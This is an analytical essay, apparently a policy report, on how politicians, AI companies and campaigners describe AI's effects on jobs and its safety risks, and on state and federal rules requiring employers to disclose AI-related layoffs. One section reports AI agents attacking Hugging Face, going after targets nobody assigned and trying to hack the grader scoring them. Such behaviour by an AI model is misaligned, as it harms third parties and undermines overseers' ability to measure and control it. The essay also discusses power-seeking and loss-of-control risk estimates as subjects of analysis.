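Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, used the same forecast as Sanders's staff. In November 2025 he and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. Hawley's statement said that AI was already replacing American workers and that experts projected it could drive unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent in the next five years.

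Hawley kept the word "could", and his claim about the present was true of some workers. But he attributed the figure to "experts" when it came from Amodei, the chief executive of one AI company. He also made the deadline six months later by counting his five years from November, whereas Amodei had counted from May. The bill fits the state of the evidence well because it would gather information without presupposing the answer.

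### Does holding office decide the story?

Mayhew's and Weaver's accounts of politicians suggest that presidents have reason to claim growth and deny losses, because voters hold them responsible for the economy, while their challengers have reason to do the reverse. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which insiders said Trump feared that any pause in AI-driven growth could bring down the wider economy. Raw Story is hostile to Trump and the insiders were anonymous, but the motive is plausible and would help to explain why he has called worries about AI safety a hoax.

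Democrats have changed their message on AI and jobs in the way the prediction requires. In July 2024, when they held the White House, Joe Biden's Council of Economic Advisers reported little evidence that AI would reduce overall employment. With the party out of the White House, Elizabeth Warren has warned of an existential threat from corporate automation. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti, a former Biden economic adviser, describes public worry about AI as an opening for Democrats that could matter in 2028. The evidence of harm grew stronger between 2024 and 2026, so some of the change may be an honest response to it.

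The Obama administration seems only a partial exception. It warned about automation while in office, but its report came out a month after his party had lost the election. In his farewell address, when he no longer had growth figures to defend, Obama said that the next wave of economic dislocation would come from automation, not from overseas.

Hawley warns about job losses even though he belongs to the president's party. So does Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who told Axios in 2025 that AI would eviscerate entry-level jobs for people under 30. Neither is responsible for the economy, and both can gain from sounding closer to workers than the White House does. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, is held responsible for his state's economy. In June 2025 he celebrated Amazon's plan to spend at least $20 billion on data centres there, with at least 1,250 permanent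 jobs and thousands more in construction. What a politician will be blamed for seems to predict these statements better than party does. But this pattern comes from a handful of well-known cases, and a proper test would have to collect every statement on the subject by governors, senators and ministers, including unremarkable ones.

Britain fits the prediction less neatly. In January 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government launched its AI plan with promises of £14 billion in private investment and 13,250 jobs, as the prediction suggests. A year later Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, admitted that some jobs would go, although she was an incumbent. In the same speech she insisted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. Nobody could check that promise, just as Clinton's listeners could not check his in 1993. Sadiq Khan, the Labour mayor of London, warned in the same month that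 AI could bring mass unemployment if nobody acted. He risked little by saying so, because a mayor can ask the national government to act.

### A gap in fear

Until recently, American workers' fears of losing their jobs to technology or AI did not divide by party. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses the Gallup Workforce Panel, a large survey of American workers repeated every few months, which asked respondents how likely it was that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years. Up to the end of 2025, 14.1 per cent of Democrats and 13.1 per cent of Republicans thought it somewhat or very likely, a difference well within chance. In the first quarter of 2026 the gap was 4.2 percentage points.

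Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do, but that difference disappears among people with similar education and reverses among people in similar occupations and industries. The new partisan gap in fear of AI is harder to explain this way. Democrats were also the more fearful side earlier, though the difference was insignificant, and they probably still are. In a poll that Axios (2026) published in May, 40 per cent of Democrats and 32 per cent of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages.

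The gap appeared about a year after Trump took office in January 2025, so it can't be explained only by partisans' tendency to grow gloomier about the economy when the other party wins the White House. It emerged as more employers began to cite AI for layoffs and after Sanders and others had taken up the subject, which fits Guisinger's view that voters pick up opinions from their parties. It could also reflect what Democrats were seeing in their own offices. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The sample is also incomplete, because Bloom and Makridis assigned independents to the party they had last named and dropped those who had never named one, which removed about a third of the responses.

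Even after the gap opened, most people in both parties did not expect to lose their own jobs to AI. Politicians in either party who say the country is already terrified of losing its livelihood, or is completely at ease, leave out most of their own voters.

### What data centres deliver

Claims about AI jobs also feature in local disputes over data centres. Trump told communities that opposed data centres that they were making a mistake, because the buildings create "tremendous amounts of jobs and money" (Falconer, *Trump says rejecting data centers is "a mistake"*, August 2026). A week later he wrote that opponents wanted to end up "backwards and poor", and that people who wanted lower taxes and "jobs all over the place" should let "Data Reign" (Novara Media, *Trump Lashes Out at Data Centre Opponents*, 2026). This is a false choice, because a county can accept a data centre on condition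 that it pays for its own power lines, or turn it down and attract something else.

The best figures on how many jobs a site brings come from OpenAI, which wants to build such sites. Its *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025) estimates that a five-gigawatt campus would cost about $100 billion and create 14,000 construction jobs, then about 4,000 permanent ones. OpenAI has every reason to make those numbers look large, so they are useful as a ceiling on direct jobs. The investment comes to $25 million per permanent job, compared with about $16 million in Shapiro's Amazon deal. OpenAI adds that local suppliers would hire many more people, but those jobs are much harder to count, and it is hard to know who would have had work anyway.

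Data-centre jobs can be good ones. Hiring Lab found that technical support and installation and maintenance together made up half of data-centre vacancies in 2026, and according to The Economist, advertised pay for the installation and maintenance jobs is about 40 per cent higher than for similar work elsewhere. Hourly pay at electrical contractors rose by nearly 8 per cent in the year to June. Electricians in the right places have benefited from AI, but most of the construction work ends once a data centre is built, and few laid-off secretaries will become electricians. Trump's claim that AI creates construction jobs is true at that scale and for the workers who get them.

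Communities have been rejecting the projects anyway. Developers cancelled 75 data-centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to a research group cited by Novara Media. At OpenAI's ratio, those projects would have employed about 18,000 builders temporarily and 5,000 people permanently nationwide.

In November, voters in 40 of 41 places decided against data centre development in local ballot measures, according to a J.P. Morgan Asset Management tally reported in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). A strategist at the firm wrote that the AI build-out "was on the ballot this year, and it lost", but noted that earlier attempts to slow it had been temporary or had struggled to make progress. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the tally overstates how one-sided opinion is across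 the country. Polls in Texas still found that 56 per cent of respondents opposed a data centre in their own community, while 29 per cent were in favour.

People were also voting about electricity bills, water and noise, so the results don't show that voters disbelieved the job promises. A resident could accept all of OpenAI's job figures and still think the jobs weren't worth a higher electricity bill. Some Republican politicians in Texas had called for tighter restrictions before the election, while their president was promising jobs everywhere.

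## How are AI's safety risks misdescribed?

A county can count the people who work at a data centre, but neither it nor its voters can check whether an AI model is safe, because the company that built the model holds most of the evidence. Politicians, companies and campaigners can therefore misdescribe AI's dangers more easily than its effect on jobs. In autumn 2026, many of them were arguing about the same event.

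In July a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents ran on OpenAI's models. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring their performance. The attempt to hack the grader suggests they were trying to get a high score, not to hurt anyone. The incident was still a serious failure of control at a leading company.

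### The hoax claim

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. His other main reason was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

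Two days later, Donald Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)).

Trump had some grounds for doubt. No AI system has taken over the world, and people have raised the alarm too early before. Amodei himself thinks the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or run cyberattacks. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most leading AI systems run on, also thinks the danger is overblown. Trump phoned him that day during a podcast recording, and they agreed there was too much alarmism. Huang would lose sales if development slowed, but he knows the industry well.

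A hoax, though, is a deliberate deception, and Trump could have known that people inside the companies believed what they were saying. A week earlier, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) had quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.) The admission was awkward for OpenAI because it was preparing to sell shares.

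Trump also contradicted himself in his posts that day. He said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that harm was possible. The government had temporarily banned one of the company's models.

His later actions did not fit the word either. On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and companies policing themselves. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had until the end of the month to form safety teams and hire outside auditors. The White House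 had also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

Some of this may have been for show. Curi (2026) reported in October that lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI's leaders as a political liability (*Washington's message to AI execs*), and the midterm elections were days away. But a hotline for incidents makes sense only if they can happen. Trump could have defended the claim that the danger was exaggerated. His adviser David Sacks made roughly that claim when he told CBS News that the worry was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

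### Regulatory capture

Sacks's more substantial objection to Amodei is that his plan for legislation is an obvious case of regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Sacks wrote in November that big labs can absorb the fixed cost of complying, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Vice President JD Vance had already said that AI companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse" (Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

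The arithmetic behind the charge is sound. If an audit cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.02 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion, and 25 per cent at a start-up with revenue of $40 million. Anthropic also has a lead to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that in September it was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

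None of that affects whether the danger is real. Sacks went further in September and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had helped start the debate, was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Even if he was right, the researcher's concerns could still be justified.

Trump, meanwhile, made the opposite argument about motive. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, asking for them goes against the companies' interests, which is a reason to believe their warnings. But if the rules would entrench the companies, Trump is wrong about bankruptcy. Which of the two men is closer to the truth depends on the rule being proposed.

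On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The table lists these principles alongside other measures that companies have sought or that critics have accused them of seeking.

| Measure | Who would bear the cost | Would it favour large firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, testing and audits | Any developer the law covers, with small ones paying most relative to revenue | Yes, unless the law exempts small developers |
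| Outside evaluators working inside AI companies | The few companies building frontier AI | Not much |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next | Mainly the company with the strongest model | No, because rivals would have time to catch up |
| Government power to block training or release | Whichever company the regulator refuses | It depends on whom the regulator listens to |
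| Exemption from antitrust law so that rivals can agree to slow down | Customers, and companies outside the agreement | Yes |
| Official approval that replaces product liability | People harmed by an approved product | Yes |
| Federal law that overrides state law | People in states with stricter rules | Yes, if the federal rules are weaker |

Amodei's own principles would benefit Anthropic less than Sacks implies. They mostly concern frontier AI, so they should not cover a custom model that an insurer uses to sort claims if Congress defines "frontier" carefully. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, since people can download them and remove the safeguards. That may be a good reason to regulate small models, but doing so would strengthen Sacks's point about cost.

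The charge fits other proposals better. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Mowshowitz wants strong regulation, so he had no reason to side with Sacks.

Sacks also objected in September to an antitrust waiver, telling the companies to stop asking for one "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). If they did not want superintelligence, he wrote, they could simply agree not to build it. But if he meant that they should agree with each other, that might get them into trouble with antitrust law, since they would be competitors agreeing to hold back a product.

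His preferred remedy was product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. The European Union is also taking this approach. From 9 December 2026, its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. Liability works well when a chatbot gives one customer ruinous advice, but badly when the damage exceeds what the company could pay, and Amodei feared damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

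Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, accepts much of what Sacks says about motives but still wants rules. He thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design the rules.

### Does any restraint hand the lead to China?

Trump said the only one happy about the "conspiracy" against AI was China. Amodei partly agrees. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If America's lead is only a few months, America would lose it by stopping for a year while its rival carried on.

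American companies' lead in released models is short. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both figures leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the true lead is probably longer. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

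China is much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but the main reason for the gap, that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, holds across China and is hard to fix quickly.

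Judging "any restraint" requires estimating how much delay each measure would cause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much bigger slowdown, modelled three of the measures in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The last two columns divide its median delays by the two estimates of the gap.

| Measure | Modelled delay | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6.5-month lead |
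|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks | 2–3 days | 2–3% | about 1% |
| A 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | about 2 weeks | 15% | 7% |
| A 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | 67% | 31% |

The first row gives the delay to dangerous capabilities and the other two give the delay to the full automation of AI research, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The calculation also assumes that Chinese companies would not slow down at all, although some of them learn from American models and would have less to learn from. Even so, the estimates don't support the claim that any restraint gives China the lead, though they do show that the longest wait would put the lead at real risk if America adopted it alone and were only three months ahead. In the same model, that wait would delay the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months.

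People who want a long slowdown agree that the American lead is short, but draw the opposite conclusion. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research first, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if talks failed. The main dispute is whether China would sign and keep such an agreement, which nobody knows. In its account of the Shenzhen talks, China said that AI should stay "always under human control", which commits it to very little.

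A choice between no restraint and defeat is therefore a false one. Trump, by looking for joint guardrails, was already trying something else.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI companies dislike talk of extinction because they think it distracts from current harms, such as biased decisions, fraud and false information. The argument is plausible, since legislators have limited time and a company might prefer a hearing about a hypothetical superintelligence to one about its chatbot's effect on teenagers.

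Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various dangers.

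Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The samples were large enough to detect a small shift in opinion. If each experiment had 3,600 people in four equal groups, it would usually detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation.

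The result is good evidence against the claim that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, but it is weaker evidence about politics. Reading a few headlines in a survey differs from following the news for years, and the experiments could not show how a Senate committee divides its time. A critic who says that safety bills have displaced bills on discrimination would need to count hearings, staff and votes.

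### What a six-week delay delays

AI companies like to describe themselves as responsible, and sometimes they give something up to prove it. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

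The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run will postpone dangerous AI by two to three days, though a listener would naturally assume about six weeks. The effect is smaller because Anthropic kept doing research, so its staff can go on improving the methods that the run will use. The forecasters think their estimate is slightly too low. They want a pause and so have some reason to belittle a smaller step, but they praised other parts of Amodei's plan. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out sounds more modest than the six-week delay, but by their model it would have about five times the effect if the company kept it up through the period of fastest progress.

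Anthropic's delay may still be worthwhile. Amodei said its main purpose was to give the company time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Six weeks of good security work could matter a great deal even if it hardly changed when dangerous capabilities arrived, and the forecasters' estimate does not measure that benefit. Amodei also admitted that Anthropic had wanted a higher standard than it had "at that time". Outsiders could judge the delay much better if they knew what the standard was and whether Anthropic met it before the January run began.

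The same problem affects the long safety reports that companies publish. Amodei said in September that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". That is a good argument for outside evaluators, whom Anthropic has since begun to let in. Under the White House accord, by contrast, companies answer mostly to their own controls and to auditors they hire. A company can therefore truthfully say it has signed the accord without having shown that its models are safe.

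### When the warnings overstate

People who warn about AI also misdescribe it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei, who warns about AI himself, thought the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction".

Some of the worst misdescriptions involve probabilities. In a 2023 talk called *The AI Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The figure came from a 2022 survey that contacted more than 4,000 researchers, of whom 738 replied and fewer than 200 answered that question. In a larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2,778 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a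 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Harris and Raskin's figure was therefore not absurd, but their audience had no way of knowing how few answers it was based on. Researchers who build AI are also not necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

A probability is more useful when its author shows how he reached it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. His estimates were 65 per cent that advanced AI agents would become feasible by 2070, 80 per cent that there would be strong incentives to build them, 40 per cent that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, 65 per cent that some would seek power in damaging ways, 40 per cent that this would grow until humanity lost control, and 95 per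 cent that the loss of control would be a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent.

Carlsmith's inputs are guesses, and he later raised his total to more than 10 per cent. But readers can see which inputs they disagree with. If they think safe agents are twice as likely to be hard to build, they can change his 40 per cent to 80 and get a total of about 10 per cent. They can't do this with Amodei's statement in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". In his November 2026 essay, he rejected the image of rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster and wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". That is a fair point about probabilities, but the claim that the risks could be "very small" needs a stated method as much as the 25 per cent did.

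The Hugging Face attack has been both exaggerated and played down. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He presented this as a worry and gave a timeframe, but the whole internet is an enormous step from one company, and a single incident cannot establish how quickly AI will get there. Rahm Emanuel, a former Democratic congressman, used Amodei's essay against Trump, accusing him of nodding off at the wheel. Sacks holds developers responsible for their own products, which makes such an attack a matter for OpenAI and its lawyers, but the people it harms may have no connection with OpenAI.

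News reports added some exaggeration. An early version of the Associated Press story on Trump's posts said that recent hacks had shown AI agents "could be working to deceive humans". A later version, which ABC News carried, said that agents "can conspire to deceive humans". The later version added Trump's hoax post but no new evidence about the hacks. VandeHei and Allen's column was headlined "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!", although Amodei had written two days earlier that stopping was undesirable. He and most of the other leaders were asking Congress for limits.

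### Calling everything Super Intelligence

On the day of the White House accord, Trump also signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", as the government's preferred term in official documents (Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gives his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand AI amid calls to rein it in.

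"Artificial intelligence" was never a precise term, but the government's use of "superintelligence" in its place causes confusion because researchers were already using that word for AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. Much of the safety debate is about whether and when to build such AI. In late November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people. Under the government's usage, their proposal could also apply to the software that sorts an agency's mail.

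The new name, "Super Intelligence", makes even a spam filter sound remarkable, which helps firms that sell them. It also makes the risks of more advanced systems easier to dismiss. An official could say that the country has used Super Intelligence for years without harm, and this would be true of spam filters. A warning that superintelligence might escape human control would then sound absurd.

### What the campaign groups paid to say

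Both sides of the argument also bought advertising. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Neither sum is a total for the whole election, and Public First Action had other donors, so the figures show only that the industry-backed side started with far more money.

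The accusation of regulatory capture applies to both Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic was paying for a campaign in favour of rules it had helped to shape, while Andreessen Horowitz was protecting the AI companies it invests in.

Many of the advertisements were not about AI. When Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress, a group affiliated with Leading the Future attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's backers. Public First Action's affiliates began with advertisements for two well-known Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts.

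An advertisement like this can be accurate about the candidate and still mislead, because it hides what the sponsor wants. A New Yorker who voted against Bores because of his work at Palantir was expressing an opinion on immigration, but Leading the Future could still have told other legislators that he lost her vote because he sponsored an AI safety law.

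## Can the law make employers state AI's part in layoffs?

American election law requires political funds such as Leading the Future to report their donors, so voters can find out who paid for an advertisement. Employers have never had a similar duty to say why they are cutting jobs. New York, Connecticut and California have now added questions about AI to the notice that larger employers must file before a mass layoff, and a bill in Congress would go further.

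### What a WARN notice contains

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of certain plant closings and mass layoffs, according to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm. The employer tells the workers or their union, as well as state and local officials, which site is affected, when the jobs will end and how many will go, so that the state can offer help early. An employer that gives the full 60 days doesn't have to give a reason.

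Layoff notice rules don't cover small or gradual layoffs. Federal law generally requires notice when an employer lays off 500 people at one site, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the staff. New York requires 90 days' notice and has lower thresholds. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) gives them as 250 full-time employees, or 25 if they are a third of the site. California requires notice for 50 layoffs within 30 days at a site with 75 or more workers.

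Suppose the insurer's 1,000 claims handlers all work in one building and it dismisses 200 of them. Because that is only a fifth of the staff, it owes no notice under federal or New York law. It would owe notice in California, but could avoid it by dismissing 40 people a month for five months. Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx cut 12 nurses in 2026, and their union blamed AI (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026). Twelve dismissals are too few to require notice in New York, whether or not the union is right.

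### New York's empty box

Since March 2025, employers filing a New York WARN notice have had to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" played a part in the layoffs. Those who tick it then specify on a second screen whether the technology was AI, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*. The signer must attest that the whole notice is true, according to Littler's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*.

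In the first year, no employer reported AI as a reason for layoffs, according to National Law Review. Giella (2026) repeated the finding in December in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, but she still wrote of "the year since" the change, though 21 months had passed. The finding is therefore well supported for the first year and less certain after that.

A count of zero is surprisingly low. New York has about 6 per cent of American payroll jobs, so its proportional share of the 54,694 cuts for which employers publicly cited AI in the first eleven months of 2025 would be about 3,400. Many of those would have been at sites below the thresholds or in other states, but probably not all.

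National Law Review suggests that either AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or employers are not reporting it. AI washing is a third possible explanation. An executive who falsely credits AI in front of investors, where the story is flattering, may refuse to repeat the claim in a document that someone has to vouch for. The zero count doesn't show whether employers are hiding AI's role or inventing it.

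The state's Department of Labor follows up with every employer, according to Kristin Devoe, a spokesperson for Governor Kathy Hochul. Amazon gave "economic" as its reason and told the department that it no longer needed people it had hired for the pandemic surge in online shopping. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, told investors that the October 2025 cuts were about culture. The two statements may concern different rounds of layoffs, and neither attributes the cuts to AI, so Amazon may have been right to leave the box blank. But the department relied on Amazon's word, and Amazon had given a different explanation elsewhere.

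### What California, Connecticut and Congress would add

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, dated 27 May 2026 in Boudjalis's *Connecticut's New AI Law*, has applied to layoff notices since 1 October. It requires employers to disclose whether the layoffs "are related to" their use of AI or another technological change, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. A new payroll system is a technological change, so an employer could answer "yes" even if AI played no part. The rule also applies only to employers that already owe a federal notice.

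California's SB 951 is more demanding. According to the final text in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automated technology caused a layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs, the employer must write at the top of its notice that it is for a technology displacement. The employer must also give the number, occupation and location of the jobs lost, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of system. The state will publish summaries of these notices and a statewide total every quarter. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and Giella reports that it takes effect in July 2027.

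The first version of the bill was much stronger. It would have required 90 days' notice, and Ogletree Deakins describes a right for displaced workers to bid first for other jobs at larger companies, along with back pay from employers that failed to comply. Legislators amended the bill eight times between March and August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026). The amendments removed a duty to tell the state when a company stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

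In its place, the state must send the legislature a report on AI and hiring by January 2028. The law lists four things the report could contain but requires only one of them. One option is a summary of existing research, so the department could comply without collecting any new data.

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would require quarterly reports to the Labor Department rather than rely on layoff notices. Listed companies and federal agencies would report how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained for reasons "substantially due" to AI. They would also report the posts they had left empty because of AI. The department would decide which private companies to include. The bill contains no penalty for failing to report or for reporting falsely.

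The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in November 2025. Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither is law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce them.

New York's legislature has passed a similar measure, the AI Labor Information Act. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would estimate each year how many people AI had displaced and how many it had led them to hire. The bill went to Governor Hochul after a final vote on 4 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters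 were still pressing her to act in September.

The table applies each measure to the insurer, assuming that software was a substantial reason for the 200 dismissals.

| Measure | Status | Link to AI that counts | Would the 200 dismissals appear? | Would unfilled posts appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff form | In use since March 2025 | Technology played a part | No, because no notice is due | No |
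| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | "Related to" AI or other technological change | No, because no notice is due | No |
| California SB 951 | In force from July 2027 | "In whole or in substantial part" | Yes, if 50 or more go within 30 days | No |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Awaiting the governor in September 2026 | "In full or in part" | Yes, as an estimate | Yes, if someone held them before |
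| Federal Clarity Act | In committee | "Substantially due" | Yes, if the insurer is a listed company | Yes, if someone held them in the previous quarter |

None of the five would record the trainee posts that the insurer would have created next year and now won't. This gap is serious because the best evidence of harm so far concerns young people whom firms did not hire.

### Why employers can leave the box blank

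Suppose the insurer lost a large client, which removed the work of 120 handlers, and bought software that does the work of the other 80. A careful lawyer could defend attributing all 200 layoffs to AI, or 80, or none. All 200 count if the test is whether AI caused the round of layoffs "in part", 80 count if the company applies that test job by job, and none count if AI has to be the main cause of the round.

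California's law defines artificial intelligence but not "substantial part". Descriptions of New York's question differ. According to National Law Review, it is whether technology "contributed" to the layoffs. Gutstein and Uddin describe it as whether the job losses are "related to" technology, and TheWrap as whether the cuts are "due to" technology. An employer could honestly answer yes to the first two and no to the third.

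An employer who is unsure whether to tick the box has little reason to do so, because ticking it invites news coverage and questions from the union and brings no benefit. "Until there's specific and clear guidance," the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The signed attestation should deter plain lies, but it does little to stop employers from interpreting an unclear question in whatever way suits them.

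The fines are also small. California can fine an employer up to $500 for each day without notice, or $30,000 over the 60-day notice period, and Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that SB 951 left the penalties unchanged. If the 200 handlers earned $60,000 each, the insurer would save $12 million a year in wages, 400 times the maximum fine. Workers can also claim back pay when an employer gives no notice at all, which could cost far more. But it isn't clear that a notice filed on time without the AI details would lead to fines or back pay.

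### Questions an employer can answer

Lawmakers could get better answers by asking about tasks instead of causes. The insurer knows what the 200 people did and who or what will do that work now, but it can't observe how many handlers it would have dismissed without the software. Employers could list each main task on a form and state whether software, the remaining staff, a contractor or workers abroad will take it over, or whether the work no longer exists. For software, they would add the system's name and the date it went into use.

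The insurer would write on such a form that software has read claim forms since March and that claims from the lost client have stopped. A reader could see both causes without asking the company to weigh them. The same questions would have helped in the dispute over Qantas.

California's notice already includes some of these questions, but an employer answers them only if it decides that technology was a substantial cause. If every employer filing a notice had to answer them, companies couldn't skip the subject by deciding doubtful cases in their own favor. They would also have less reason to fear answering, since a completed technology section would no longer single anyone out.

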